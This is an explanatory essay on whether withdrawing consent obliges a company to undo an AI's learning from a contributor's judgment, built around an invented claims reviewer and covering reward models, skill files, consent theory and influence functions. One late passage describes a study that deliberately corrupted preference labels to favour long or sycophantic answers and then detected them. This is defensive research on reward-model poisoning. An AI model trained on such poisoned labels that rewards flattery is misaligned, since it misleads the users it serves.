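# Honoring withdrawn consent after an AI has learned from someone's judgment

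## What does an AI take from a person whose judgment it learns?

Developers train AI systems partly on the decisions of particular people. A model can learn from a reviewer's choice between two answers, an engineer's corrections to a machine's draft, a nurse's write-up of an unusual case, or ten years of an office worker's messages. A *contributor* is the person behind such material. Many contributors gave permission for this use, and some later want to end it. *Withdrawal* (or revocation) of consent means ending a permission that was valid when given. It differs from a finding that the permission was never valid, for example because someone deceived the contributor.

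When people withdraw consent to the use of a photograph or a home address, they are asking whoever holds it to stop using it and delete it. Withdrawal is harder to honor for judgment, because a model may already decide cases somewhat as the contributor would, and it is not obvious that any item remains to delete. We therefore need to know what the system took and where it went before we can ask what a company owes the contributor.

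Mara, an invented example, is a senior claims reviewer at an insurance company. Her employer asked its reviewers to compare pairs of AI-drafted claim decisions, and Mara made 3,000 of the 60,000 comparisons. She also wrote 200 case notes on difficult claims. The company summarized her methods in a text file for its AI agents, fine-tuned an assistant on her work, and then trained a smaller, cheaper model on the assistant's outputs. Mara understood all of this, was free to refuse, and agreed to it, but she now withdraws her consent.

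### How a decision becomes part of a model

A language model is a long list of numbers, called *weights*, used to predict what comes next in a text. During training, the developer's software feeds the model some text, measures the error in its prediction (the *loss*), adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The first and broadest round, pretraining, produces a model that continues documents and does little else. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B after pretraining alone. Asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplied the right name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

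Fine-tuning continues the same process on a smaller set of chosen examples, which could include Mara's case notes. The software would present a claim as the question and her note as the answer, and each update would make the model slightly more likely to predict the next word of her note.

Her comparisons take a longer route. Each one is an item of *preference data*, a record of which of two answers a person judged better. From many such records the developer first trains a *reward model*, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, a score for the answer. The standard recipe borrows the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has some hidden strength, and that the probability of a judge preferring one item to another is the first item's share of their combined strength. If one writes each strength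 as the exponential of a score, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the answer Mara chose, $y_r$ the one she rejected, and $r_\theta$ the score from a reward model with weights $\theta$. The loss for her one comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability:

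$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

The loss is small when the reward model scores Mara's choice well above the alternative and large when it scores her choice below it. The loss is about 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when her choice leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two. Differentiating the loss shows that a comparison pushes on the score gap with strength $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$, so a comparison the model gets wrong by two points pushes about seven times as hard as one it gets right by two. How much Mara's choice changes the model therefore depends on what the model has already learned from everyone else's choices.

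The formula also omits whether the chosen answer is correct and who chose it. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer need only be better than the other, and both may be wrong. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines a feedback data point as a prompt, two responses and a binary label, with nothing to identify the judge. Unless the company keeps a separate list of who labeled what, Mara's comparisons are anonymous once they enter the sum. They make up five percent of its terms but don't necessarily account for five percent of the resulting behavior, because some comparisons push the model more than others.

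In the last step, the assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Mara never saw these answers, so the scores are predictions of what she and her colleagues would have preferred. Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimization. With either method, her choices end up as small changes to weights that other people's choices also change.

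### Facts, wording and ways of deciding

One of Mara's notes records that an old policy form covers burst pipes only inside the building, a fact anyone could learn from the form. Another contains a neat sentence about what a water stain can and cannot prove, which is a piece of expression that someone could find by searching for it. The notes and comparisons together also show a pattern in her decisions. Mara tends to pay late claims when the story stays the same under dull questions, and to query claims whose paperwork is a little too complete. *Learned judgment* is a disposition of this kind that a system has acquired from a person's decisions.

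It is hard to point to where Mara supplied her judgment. The usual explanation comes from Michael Polanyi, a scientist and philosopher who was writing about human skill. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps balance without being able to explain how. A medical student can memorize the symptoms in a textbook but needs practice at the bedside to learn how to apply them. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. A diagnostician attends to the disease while relying on dozens of small clues to it. If the diagnostician focuses on one clue alone, it stops working as a clue and even looks different, because the judgment consists in how the clues combine.

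Polanyi's account applies quite naturally to datasets, though he did not write about them. A comparison records the outcome of Mara's judgment but none of the clues she used. A case note includes the few clues she noticed herself using, but mostly leaves out how she weighed them. Her way of reading a claim can't be found in any single comparison or note because it is a pattern across thousands of decisions. A patient interviewer could still get some of her method onto paper, since Polanyi grants that attention can make some tacit elements explicit, as motion studies do for manual skills.

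People can often teach what they cannot put into words. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, holds that a pupil learning to recognize a disease or a rock must discover, through their own effort, something the teacher could not say. Fine-tuning on examples resembles this more than it resembles following written instructions, and there is some evidence that it succeeds where instructions fall short. In June 2026 a team at the investment firm Bridgewater described such a case in Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*. The tasks were small, everyday ones for investors, such as deciding whether a news article deserves a senior colleague's attention. Leading general-purpose models reached about 50 percent accuracy when given only a description of the tasks. Instructions written by the firm's experts raised this to the mid-70s, and the best result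 from prompting was 78.2 percent. An open model trained on labels that experts had corrected reached 84.7 percent.

Newer general models may have narrowed that gap, and training teaches a model the format of a task along with any judgment about it. But Bridgewater's first attempt, which used labels bought from non-experts, went poorly. The team then sent experts only the examples where the trained model's answer differed from the training label. So the improvement seems to have come partly from the experts' knowledge, which they supplied as verdicts on those examples, without explanations.

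A model can also learn a disposition from records of choices and apply it to cases outside those records. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), three training methods each improved a model's predictions of how people choose between risky options, including on problems absent from the training set. That model was learning to predict human choice in general. Learning one named reviewer's manner from a twentieth of the data is a subtler task, and the result does not settle whether it happens.

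Written descriptions have a weaker record so far. In *mimeo*, Kassis (2026) built a tool that compiles a public figure's essays and talks into a file for an AI agent, and tested separately whether the file supplies knowledge, a recognizable voice, or the person's judgment. The agent answered all 20 obscure questions with the file, and never more than 10 without access to the sources. The perfect score is unsurprising because the questions came from the same material as the file. Judges recognized the expert's voice well above chance, but a profile written only from the model's memory was at least as recognizable, so a familiar voice is weak evidence that anyone used the person's material. The tests could not show whether the file conveys judgment, because the agent found 95 to 97 percent of the planted problems without a file, which left almost no room for improvement.

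If the assistant, like a pupil, has to discover the skill for itself, then its skill is partly Mara's and partly the product of everything else the model learned before it was trained on her decisions. The Bridgewater team wrote that training lets the model "develop its own judgment." Even if that is a figure of speech, separating out exactly what is Mara's and returning it to her would be difficult.

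### The five places where it can end up

Once a contributor's judgment has entered a company's systems, it can remain in stored records, written summaries, model weights, later models derived from them, and the organization's habits and rules, often in several of these at once. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, follow a single correction by a customer-support worker, who replaces an assistant's unsuitable reply with an approved hardship exception. The correction goes into a log, and a quality team turns it into a reference example for others to retrieve. The old and new replies become a preference pair that helps tune a model, and the tuned component goes into the next assistant. Each step leaves the earlier copies in place and makes the worker's contribution harder to trace or undo.

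Stored records are the easiest to delete. A *record* is the item itself, such as a message, a label or a case note. If the company saved Mara's name with each one, it can list her 3,000 comparisons and 200 notes and delete them. Copies are harder to track. Systems that look up documents for a model routinely cut them into pieces, index the pieces and cache the results, and Ekelhart and colleagues warn that a company may no longer be able to list where all the pieces went.

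The next form is the written summary, and the most important kind at present is the *skill file*. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) describes the common format: a text file with a name, a description of at most 1,024 characters, and a body of instructions. An agent loads the descriptions when it starts up and reads the body only when a task seems to call for it. People can write these files by hand, but tools like *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (2026) now generate them from a colleague's documents, chats and reviews. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 61 professionals worked through simulated office tasks, and a language model then wrote a skill from their finished work, their written reasoning and their conversations with simulated coworkers. Participants who agreed to let AI systems reuse their material withheld the conversations more often than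 the finished work or the reasoning. Once a skill has been extracted from all three, they can no longer withhold only the conversations, because the sources have been merged into one set of instructions.

Mara's own skill file is easy to find and delete. Removing her contribution from a file that also draws on four other reviewers is harder, because a sentence such as "question claims with unusually complete paperwork" might come from her, a colleague, company policy, or the summarizing model's own inference. Deleting the notes used to create the file doesn't change the file itself.

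Training records can show that Mara's comparisons were used, but in the model's weights her contribution exists only as slight differences spread across numbers that also encode everyone else's. A partial exception is the adapter, a small separate set of weights that some developers train on top of a frozen model and can later remove. However, Ekelhart and colleagues point out that an adapter trained on all the reviewers' comparisons can be removed only as a whole, so the other reviewers' 57,000 comparisons would go with Mara's 3,000. The other direct remedy is to retrain the model without her comparisons, which costs money and is possible only if the company has kept the remaining data in usable form.

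The smaller model in Mara's case is a *descendant model*, one that developers trained from an earlier model or on its outputs. It learned from the assistant's answers and never processed Mara's own writing, so a search of its training data for her name or sentences would find nothing, even if it reproduced her way of reading claims perfectly. Erasing her records or the assistant would not change it. Ekelhart and colleagues give the example of a rule that deletes logs after ninety days but does not affect a model tuned on those logs in week two. Finding Mara's part in a descendant depends entirely on whether someone recorded which model came from which. Deleting the descendant is simple for the company that holds it but may be impossible once copies have gone elsewhere.

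Employers were collecting workers' know-how long before AI. In the early twentieth century, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers onto factory floors with stopwatches and notebooks to write down what the workers knew, as Sarah O'Connor recounts in *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026). AI adds a faster way to transfer that know-how. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant. Productivity rose by 15 percent on average, and less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality. The assistant had learned from the conversations of successful workers, so part of the gain plausibly came from skilled colleagues' methods reaching novices. An earlier working-paper version (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) adds that the assistance "may lead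 to worker learning," in which case novices would keep some of the skill after the assistant was gone.

Suppose Mara's company has also adopted a rule, based on the assistant's pattern of decisions, that reviewers must call the claimant before denying a late claim. The company can find that rule in its handbook and withdraw it, though the handbook probably doesn't mention Mara. Some of her colleagues, however, now read a claim file much as she does, and if Polanyi is right, few of them could tell which of their habits came from her.

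## What changes when someone withdraws consent?

When Mara agreed to let the company learn from her work, she allowed it to use her comparisons and notes in ways that would otherwise have wronged her, though the material itself did not change. Philosophers call this a *normative power*, an ability to alter rights and duties simply by choosing to. Promising is another. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd calls both powers seemingly magical in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 1996). In a later review, *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?* (Hurd, 2005), she writes that consent "turns trespasses into dinner parties."

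*Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* reproduces a definition of consent by Raz, another legal philosopher, from a 1986 book. For behavior to count as consent, the person must believe that it will change someone else's rights or duties, that it will do so because they act with this belief, and that observers will understand it that way. Falling into a river also changes what bystanders ought to do, but only because the person needs help. Mara changed what the company could do by signing a form that both sides understood to have that effect.

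A person's consent removes only their own objection. Mara's case notes describe other people's burst pipes and medical bills, and her signature did not change any duty the company owes those people.

### Permissions, gifts and promises

Whether Mara can take her agreement back depends on what kind of agreement it was. *Fickle consent* (Dougherty, 2013) gives an example of a permission that can be revoked. Bethany tells an acquaintance that he may cut across her lawn. Before he does, she wrongly comes to believe that he is responsible for the disappearance of her garden gnome, and she withdraws her permission. He must then keep off the lawn, even though he can prove his innocence and knows she will later say that crossing would have been fine.

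If Bethany had given him her lawnmower, she could only ask for it back, because a gift transfers the right and leaves no permission to withdraw. A promise puts a duty on the speaker, who cannot cancel it by having second thoughts, whereas consent lifts a duty from someone else. All consent is a waiver in the sense that it sets aside a claim, but people often use the word for giving up a claim for good, as when a library waives a fine. A real employment contract might mix these, for example by transferring the case notes to the employer outright while permitting training on them only for as long as the reviewer agrees, but Mara gave a revocable permission.

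Dougherty points out that both of Bethany's decisions are hers, and that people still govern themselves when they act on an old promise, so respect for her autonomy is not enough to explain why her second decision should count for more than her first. Dougherty instead compares two rules that people could live by, a revocable rule under which present dissent overrides past consent and a final rule under which the first consent stands. The revocable rule lets people act on what they have learned since, and protects them when they have spoken carelessly. It is also easier to follow, because anyone in doubt can ask the person now, whereas settling a dispute about last month's wording depends on memory. The final rule makes planning easier, but people can get much of that benefit under the revocable rule by promising not to withdraw. Someone who breaks such a promise does wrong, but others must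 still respect the withdrawal.

These reasons apply unevenly to Mara. She signed a form, so nobody needs to rely on memory to establish what she agreed to. But she agreed before anyone could show her how the assistant would treat claimants, and being able to change one's mind is valuable when that kind of knowledge comes later.

*Can Consent be Irrevocable?* (Sun, 2025) defends a firmer right to withdraw, but only for what others do to our bodies. In Sun's main example, Jessica tells her boyfriend to push her off a cliff on a rope swing if she can't bring herself to jump. At the edge she begs him not to, and he pushes her. Sun holds that he wronged her because people lack the authority to deny their future selves the ability to protect their bodies. In Sun's view, this is true even though Jessica had planned for her change of mind and was glad afterwards. Sun accepts that consent over property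 can be irrevocable, as with gifts. A company that runs a model does nothing to Mara's body, so her claim must rest mainly on Dougherty's more practical reasons, which allow exceptions. Dougherty grants one for contracts, such as leases, where the other party relies heavily on the consent and the consenter has little to lose by keeping to it.

All of this assumes that the original consent was valid. If a manager had threatened to fire Mara unless she signed, or had lied that the comparisons were for a staff course, there would be nothing to withdraw. Hurd argues that coerced consent is no consent at all, since it gives the other party no right to act. The company would then have wronged Mara by training the assistant. But it had her permission when it trained the assistant, and her later regret does not make that training a wrong. Later approval cannot excuse an earlier wrong either. Sun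 imagines a surgeon who, while repairing a broken nose, also reshapes it against the patient's clear instructions. The patient loves the new nose, but the surgeon has still wronged him.

### Five levels of honoring a withdrawal

Ending a permission can require several different things, which we can call *levels of honoring*. In Mara's case they are:

1. **Stop collecting.** The company gathers no new comparisons or notes from her.
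2. **Stop using the record.** It no longer trains on her stored comparisons or lets an agent look up her notes. Deleting them is the surest way.
3. **Stop using what it derived from the record.** It takes the skill file, the assistant and the smaller model out of service, or at least stops relying on whatever in them came from her.
4. **Restore what would have been without it.** It replaces them with the versions it would have had if she had never contributed. Switching off the assistant would not achieve this, since the company would still have had an assistant built from the other reviewers' work.
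5. **Acknowledge or compensate.** It credits or pays her for what it keeps or cannot undo.

Which of these does withdrawal actually demand? Our intuitions about AI are not very reliable, so it helps to begin with more familiar cases.

Suppose a violin maker trains an apprentice for six years, quarrels with him, and forbids him to use what he learned. The teacher can bar the apprentice from the workshop and ask for the templates back, so the apprentice must stop collecting the teacher's work and stop using the record of it. Few people would say that he must also stop making violins. Even if a pill could erase exactly what this teacher had taught him, he would surely have no duty to take it. The skill is now part of how he thinks and earns his living, he did much of the work of acquiring it, and the teacher knew all along that apprentices go on to work alone. The apprentice may still owe some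 acknowledgment, such as being honest about where he trained.

A shared recipe is easier to give up. Suppose a friend shares her grandmother's dumpling recipe with a cook, then objects when the dumplings appear on a restaurant menu. The cook still remembers the recipe, but she knows when she is using it and can make something else. If the friend only lent it, the cook should return the card and take the dish off the menu, so withdrawal covers what she makes from the recipe as well as the written copy. If the friend gave it away, as people usually do with recipes, the cook might stop out of kindness but isn't obliged to. In both cases, the friend's claim weakens as the cook changes the filling and the dough, until it's hard to say whose dumplings they are.

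A man might let a charity publish his photograph and later change his mind. The charity should remove it from its website and stop printing leaflets with it, because each new display shows him to new people. It should also take down a poster that an artist painted from the photograph, if people can recognize him in it. If the charity learned from his leaflet that close-up portraits bring in more donations, he can't plausibly ask it to forget that, because the lesson came from his photograph but doesn't show him. Withdrawing consent also can't change the fact that some people have already seen the photograph.

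A donor who withdraws a stored blood sample has a strong claim over the sample and any genetic data a laboratory has read from it, since both can reveal things about her that she may not know. The research bank should take no more blood, destroy what it has, and stop using her sequence. A published average over ten thousand donors seems different, because her contribution to it is tiny and reveals nothing about her. Other researchers may have built on the figure, and recalculating it without her would take a lot of work and protect her very little.

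So withdrawal can extend to derived material, but much depends on whether that material still exposes or represents the contributor, and whether its holder can give it up without losing something that has become their own. Mara's stored notes are like the photograph on the website. A skill file with her name at the top is like the recipe, because the company can tell its agents not to read it. The assistant is harder to classify. Like the apprentice, it learned from examples, and its decisions don't display Mara to anyone. But it has no livelihood to lose, and the company can replace it like any other equipment. If the apprentice is exempt because he has a claim to his own mind and working life, that exemption doesn't automatically extend to the company.

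### Does withdrawal reach learned judgment?

The case for saying that it does can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Mara's consent covered the continuing use of her judgment, as well as the act of training.
2. The assistant's present behavior is a continuing use of her judgment.
3. Withdrawal ends permission for continuing use.
4. Therefore the behavior must stop or change.

The conclusion does follow, and the premises sound reasonable, but each one is open to a serious objection.

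The problem with the first premise is that nobody owns a way of judging. A new colleague could sit beside Mara for a year and learn to read claims as she does without asking anyone's permission. Consent releases people from a duty, so if nobody had a duty not to imitate Mara, her consent wasn't needed for that. On this view, she permitted the company to use her comparisons and notes, but she never had the right to permit or forbid the resulting skill.

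A defender of the argument can reply that it doesn't need ownership. A portrait sitter doesn't own his appearance in a way that forbids others to resemble or remember him, but if he agrees to pose only on certain conditions, a photographer who accepts them has to keep to them. Likewise, Mara was free to refuse to provide the comparisons, so she could agree to provide them on terms that covered whatever the company made from them. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it makes the premise depend entirely on what she and the company agreed. If the form said that the company could use models trained on her work for as long as she consented, the premise is true. If she only agreed to let the company train a model once, it's probably false. The argument therefore applies only to contributors whose terms covered use after training.

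The objection to the second premise is that the learning is over. The company trained the assistant in the spring, the weights are now fixed, and nobody opens Mara's notes when a claim comes in. A customer can stop a barber halfway through a haircut but can't withdraw consent to it a week later, because the barber has finished.

But the company still runs the assistant every day, and it trained on Mara's comparisons to improve the decisions the assistant makes now. Taking a photograph is also over in an instant, yet each new print uses the sitter's image. This analogy helps the argument but also exposes a weakness in it, because every print shows the sitter, whereas many of the assistant's decisions might have come out the same if Mara had never worked there. Her judgment is in use, in any sense worth caring about, only where her contribution changes what the assistant does. That is a question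 of fact, and the company can't settle it by pointing out that her comparisons were in the training set.

The company can dispute the third premise by saying that others relied on her permission. It spent money on the assistant, retired the old system, and told claimants to expect answers within two days. Dougherty's exception for leases, under which a landlord can't suddenly end a tenant's right to be in the apartment, was meant for this sort of reliance.

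A landlord can usually end it with reasonable notice, though, and the company's reliance may similarly earn it time to finish the cases in progress and build a replacement, rather than a permanent right to continue. The company also knew that the consent was revocable. If it needed five years of certainty, it could have asked Mara for a five-year commitment, and she could have asked for more money. The claimants are in a stronger position because they never accepted the risk that Mara would withdraw, and a sudden shutdown might delay payments they badly need. Dougherty allows that other moral considerations can outweigh a person's dissent. For example, someone running from a violent mob may cross Bethany's lawn whether or not she agrees.

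The runner still doesn't have Bethany's permission, and this has consequences. Sun describes someone who promised never to lie to their spouse but does so to protect a friend's privacy. The lie may be right on balance, but an apology is still appropriate. If the company keeps the assistant running for the claimants' sake after Mara withdraws her consent, it is also overriding her and should admit that, and perhaps pay her for the extra months.

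The argument from continuing use is therefore sound for contributors whose terms covered later use and whose contributions still affect what the model does. It requires that the company stop using the contribution, though others' reliance may justify a delay. Restoration matters mainly as a way for the company to do this and still have an assistant.

### Consent that nobody can undo

So far we have assumed that the company could comply if it chose to. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) doubt that this is generally true. They describe a "temporality problem": people consent at one moment and for a limited time, as they do for an operation, but AI systems create an open-ended relationship between people and what a model makes from their data. They think this makes revocable consent problematic at best and meaningless at worst.

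Pistilli and Trevelin divide the problem into persistence, evolution and multiplication. Persistence means a person's data continues to influence a model's outputs after the person withdraws, with no clear way to remove that influence short of complete retraining. Evolution means developers keep modifying the model, so the data affects outputs in ways increasingly far from what the person had in mind. Multiplication means a model's outputs become training data for other models. They call the result "consent decay," a progressive weakening of the link between the original authorization and later uses. All three affect Mara. Her comparisons persist in the assistant's weights, an update next spring will change what they contribute, and the smaller model has already learned from the assistant's answers.

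I think the main difficulty is that what an AI has learned from someone persists, though it is often too strong to call honoring the withdrawal "impossible". The company may be unable to cleanly remove Mara's influence from the assistant, but it can immediately stop using every copy it holds. Pistilli and Trevelin add that patterns may linger even after retraining. A model retrained from scratch keeps nothing from the old one, so this can happen only if the new training data contains those patterns, for instance because it includes the old assistant's answers.

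"Consent decay" also conflates two situations that call for different remedies. If Mara's form covered the assistant but not a second model, the company never had her permission to train the second model, so there was none to decay. If the form did cover it, her permission remained in full force until she withdrew it. The weakening link that Pistilli and Trevelin describe is a good reason to write narrower forms and to ask again when plans change, but it doesn't mean that a permission has expired.

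People can validly consent to something irreversible, such as having an appendix removed, so a contributor's consent is not necessarily void because her influence can't be removed from the model. One might argue that it was void from the start if she wrongly believed she could withdraw, since consent must be informed. But even if her original consent was valid, a company that goes on using the model may need her permission every day, unlike a surgeon, who needs no further permission once the operation is over.

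Sun, writing about bodily consent, compares a shop with a generous returns policy to one where all sales are final. A sensible customer checks a sweater more carefully in the second shop, because a mistake will cost more. Similarly, someone may know enough to consent to an act but not enough to consent to it irrevocably. Sun concludes that such consent is valid until the person revokes it. On this view, the company was entitled to train the assistant and use it until the day Mara withdrew, even if neither side had thought hard about removal. After that day, it lacks permission for any continuing use her consent covered, even if removal is difficult, because the company created that difficulty.

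That leaves the asker with a duty to speak up beforehand. The company should have told Mara plainly that it could delete her notes but could not promise to remove their effect on a trained model, and what it would do instead. If it told her she could take everything back at any time, knowing this was false, and she signed because of it, the deception seems to void her consent. Pistilli and Trevelin end by recommending a view that also shifts the burden to the asker. They draw on work by Catherine Flick, Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill that treats informed consent as a "waiver of normative expectations" rather than an exercise of autonomy. People ordinarily expect that others won't do certain things to them or with what is theirs, and consent sets some of those expectations aside for a particular purpose. Anyone who asks for such a waiver has to make clear which expectations it covers and for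 how long.

### Withdrawal from medical research

Medical researchers faced this problem before most AI companies did. UK Biobank holds health and genetic data from 500,000 British residents and makes it available to scientists. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, had already trained a model on some of this data when UK Biobank emailed him that some participants in his project had withdrawn. *A.I.'s un-learning problem* (Pastis, 2023) quotes the email, which reminded researchers that participants are "free to withdraw from the UK Biobank at any time" and can request that their data no longer be used. Zou was discussing the email in a seminar by 2019.

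UK Biobank could send that message because it could connect the people who withdrew with the project that held their data. Many companies could not do the same for their labelers. However, in the passage Pastis quotes, UK Biobank asks only about data. To comply, a researcher with a spreadsheet can stop using the record by deleting some rows and leaving them out of the next analysis. Zou also had a model, and found that removing a few participants from it was nearly impossible without starting again.

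Researchers can have good reasons to keep what they learned before a participant left. People often drop out of a drug trial because the drug makes them ill. If the investigators erased the data from everyone who left, the drug would look safer than it is, and future patients would be harmed. Something similar could happen at Mara's company if the reviewers who withdraw are mostly those who think the assistant is too harsh on late claims. An assistant retrained without their judgments would be even harsher. Mara might reasonably want to know this before she insists on restoration, but it gives the company no right to overrule her.

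A trained model also differs from a completed study because it may still hold information about a participant. A trial's finding, perhaps that a drug lowers blood pressure by five points, reveals nothing about any one participant. Doctors keep using such findings, so continued use alone doesn't set a model apart. *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data*, a 2026 article from Stanford Law School, explains that a model can infer a person's traits or health risks without access to their stored DNA sequence if it has learned the relevant patterns. The article argues that data protection law, which developed around records that someone can find and erase, fits such a model badly.

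The article also asks what should happen when one sibling consents to the use of their DNA and the other requests deletion. Even if a developer removed one sibling's data perfectly, the model could retain patterns the family shares. Mara's colleagues are in a comparable position. Several learned the job from her, and their comparisons, which they have not withdrawn, probably reflect some of her habits. An assistant retrained without her 3,000 comparisons might therefore still query claims whose paperwork is a little too complete. I don't think she could object to that. Her withdrawal ends her own permission, not her colleagues'. Restoration means returning to the assistant the company would have had without her contribution, and that assistant may well resemble her.

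In other respects, the genetic case is a poor guide to Mara's. A donor withdraws partly because a model might disclose something intimate about her or her family. An assistant that learned from Mara to be wary of tidy paperwork discloses almost nothing about her. She is more likely to object that the company still profits from her skill, or uses it to treat people in ways she dislikes, and protecting her privacy would address neither complaint. The reasons for keeping the model also differ. The Stanford article suggests that the solution is probably to govern how AI remembers rather than to require absolute erasure, partly because genomic models could lead to breakthroughs that save millions of people. An insurer has no comparable public benefit to weigh against Mara's withdrawal, and would have to show that its claimants need the claims assistant.

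## Can one person's effect on a model be measured?

If the company has to stop using Mara's judgment, it needs to know where her 3,000 comparisons still change what the assistant does. The obvious test is to train the model again without them. The *leave-one-out effect* of a contribution is the difference between the model that exists and the one that would have resulted without that contribution. To put a number on it, someone has to choose a behavior to measure, such as the score the reward model gives to a letter approving a late claim. Call that score $f$. If $\hat\theta$ stands for the weights after training on all 60,000 comparisons, and $\hat\theta_{-M}$ for the weights after training on the 57,000 that aren't Mara's, her effect is

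$$f(\hat\theta_{-M}) - f(\hat\theta)$$

A negative number means the letter would score lower without her, so her comparisons were supporting approval.

Retraining a reward model once for Mara may be affordable. Min and colleagues trained one with eight billion weights on a single graphics card by adjusting only a small adapter. But to see what changes for claimants, the company would also have to train a new assistant and a new smaller model, then repeat all of this for the next reviewer who withdraws. Measuring the effect of each comparison separately would take 60,000 retrainings. Researchers therefore usually estimate the effect from the model they already have.

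### Estimating the effect without retraining

The standard estimate is the *influence function*, which the statistician Frank Hampel developed in the 1970s and machine-learning researchers adapted to neural networks in 2017. Suppose a model is a single number, fitted to the scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9 that five reviewers gave a draft letter. Minimizing the average of half the squared distance to each score gives the mean, 5. Without the 9, the mean is 4, so the leave-one-out effect of the 9 is −1.

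Instead of removing an example outright, we can change its weight very slightly and see how fast the fitted model moves. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on example $i$, and give example $k$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left\{ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell_k(\theta) \right\}$$

Every example starts with weight $1/N$, so setting $\varepsilon = -1/N$ removes example $k$ completely.

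The *gradient* of a loss, written $\nabla\ell$, is a list with one entry for each weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. At the lowest point of the total loss the total gradient is zero, since otherwise a small step would still reduce the loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_k(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

This holds for every small $\varepsilon$, so the left side doesn't change as $\varepsilon$ changes. Differentiating it at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

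$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla\ell_k(\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_k(\hat\theta)$$

Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, a table of how quickly the gradient of the average loss changes as each weight moves. One can think of it as a measure of how firmly the whole dataset holds the weights in place. A push from one example hardly moves the weights where the loss rises steeply on both sides of their fitted values, but moves them a long way where the loss is nearly flat.

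The last step carries the movement of the weights through to the behavior $f$. Multiplying by the gradient of $f$ and setting $\varepsilon = -1/N$ gives the estimated effect of removing example $k$:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-k}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_k(\hat\theta)$$

For the five scores, the gradient of the 9's loss at the fitted value is $5 - 9 = -4$, the Hessian is 1, and $f$ is the fitted number. The estimate is therefore $-4/5 = -0.8$, although the true change is −1. The estimate is too small because it assumes the fitted number changes linearly with $\varepsilon$. The fitted number is $(5 + 9\varepsilon)/(1 + \varepsilon)$, and its slope grows from 4 to 6.25 as the 9 loses its weight, because the four 4s make up a growing share of the remaining weight. Equivalently, the error comes from using a Hessian that still includes the 9. With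 only the four 4s, the Hessian is 0.8, and $-0.8/0.8$ is exactly −1.

For a plain average, this error is small when the dataset is large. Removing 3,000 of 60,000 scores would give an estimate 5 percent too small. The problem is worse for neural networks, because the derivation assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Developers usually stop earlier, and the loss surface has flat stretches and directions that curve downward. The Hessian is also far too big to compute. The adapter that Min and colleagues trained had 42 million adjustable weights, so its full Hessian would have nearly two quadrillion entries, and they had to use a rough approximation instead.

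A comparison barely changes a reward model that already predicts it confidently, so a comparison that took Mara great skill to make can have almost no estimated influence.

### Tracing how a labeler judges

Influence functions are already useful for finding preference labels that distort a reward model. Min and colleagues deliberately corrupted a set of 15,000 comparisons of how helpful an AI's answers were. In one version they flipped 6.56 percent of the labels to favor longer answers, and in another 4.17 percent to favor sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They then estimated how each comparison affected the reward model's loss on a separate set of trusted judgments. The trusted set for length held 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was also concise, and the one for sycophancy held 171 in which the better answer didn't flatter.

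They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random corrupted label above a random sound one, so guessing scores 0.5. The influence method scored 0.8 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for statistical methods that look for unusual or uncertain examples. At the same false alarm rate, it also caught more corrupted labels than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models from 2024.

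Min and colleagues also applied the length detector to the original labels, which had no planted errors. People checked the 100 most suspicious comparisons and found that 47 were mislabeled, 38 were correct and 15 were ties. In a random hundred, 13 were mislabeled. A high score is therefore a good reason to recheck a label, but not enough to blame the person who made it.

Their last experiment is closer to Mara's situation. It simulated an expert labeler, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob, using answers that real people had scored for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each labeler's strategy was a set of four weights, one for each quality. Alice gave the most weight to correctness and counted verbosity slightly against an answer. Bob labeled 8,218 pairs to train the reward model, and Alice labeled 432. Influence scores were then used to identify which of Bob's labels helped or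 hurt the model's predictions of Alice's choices, and a simple classifier used those labels to adjust Bob's weights. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percent, but it fell when the same procedure used labels chosen by two other methods.

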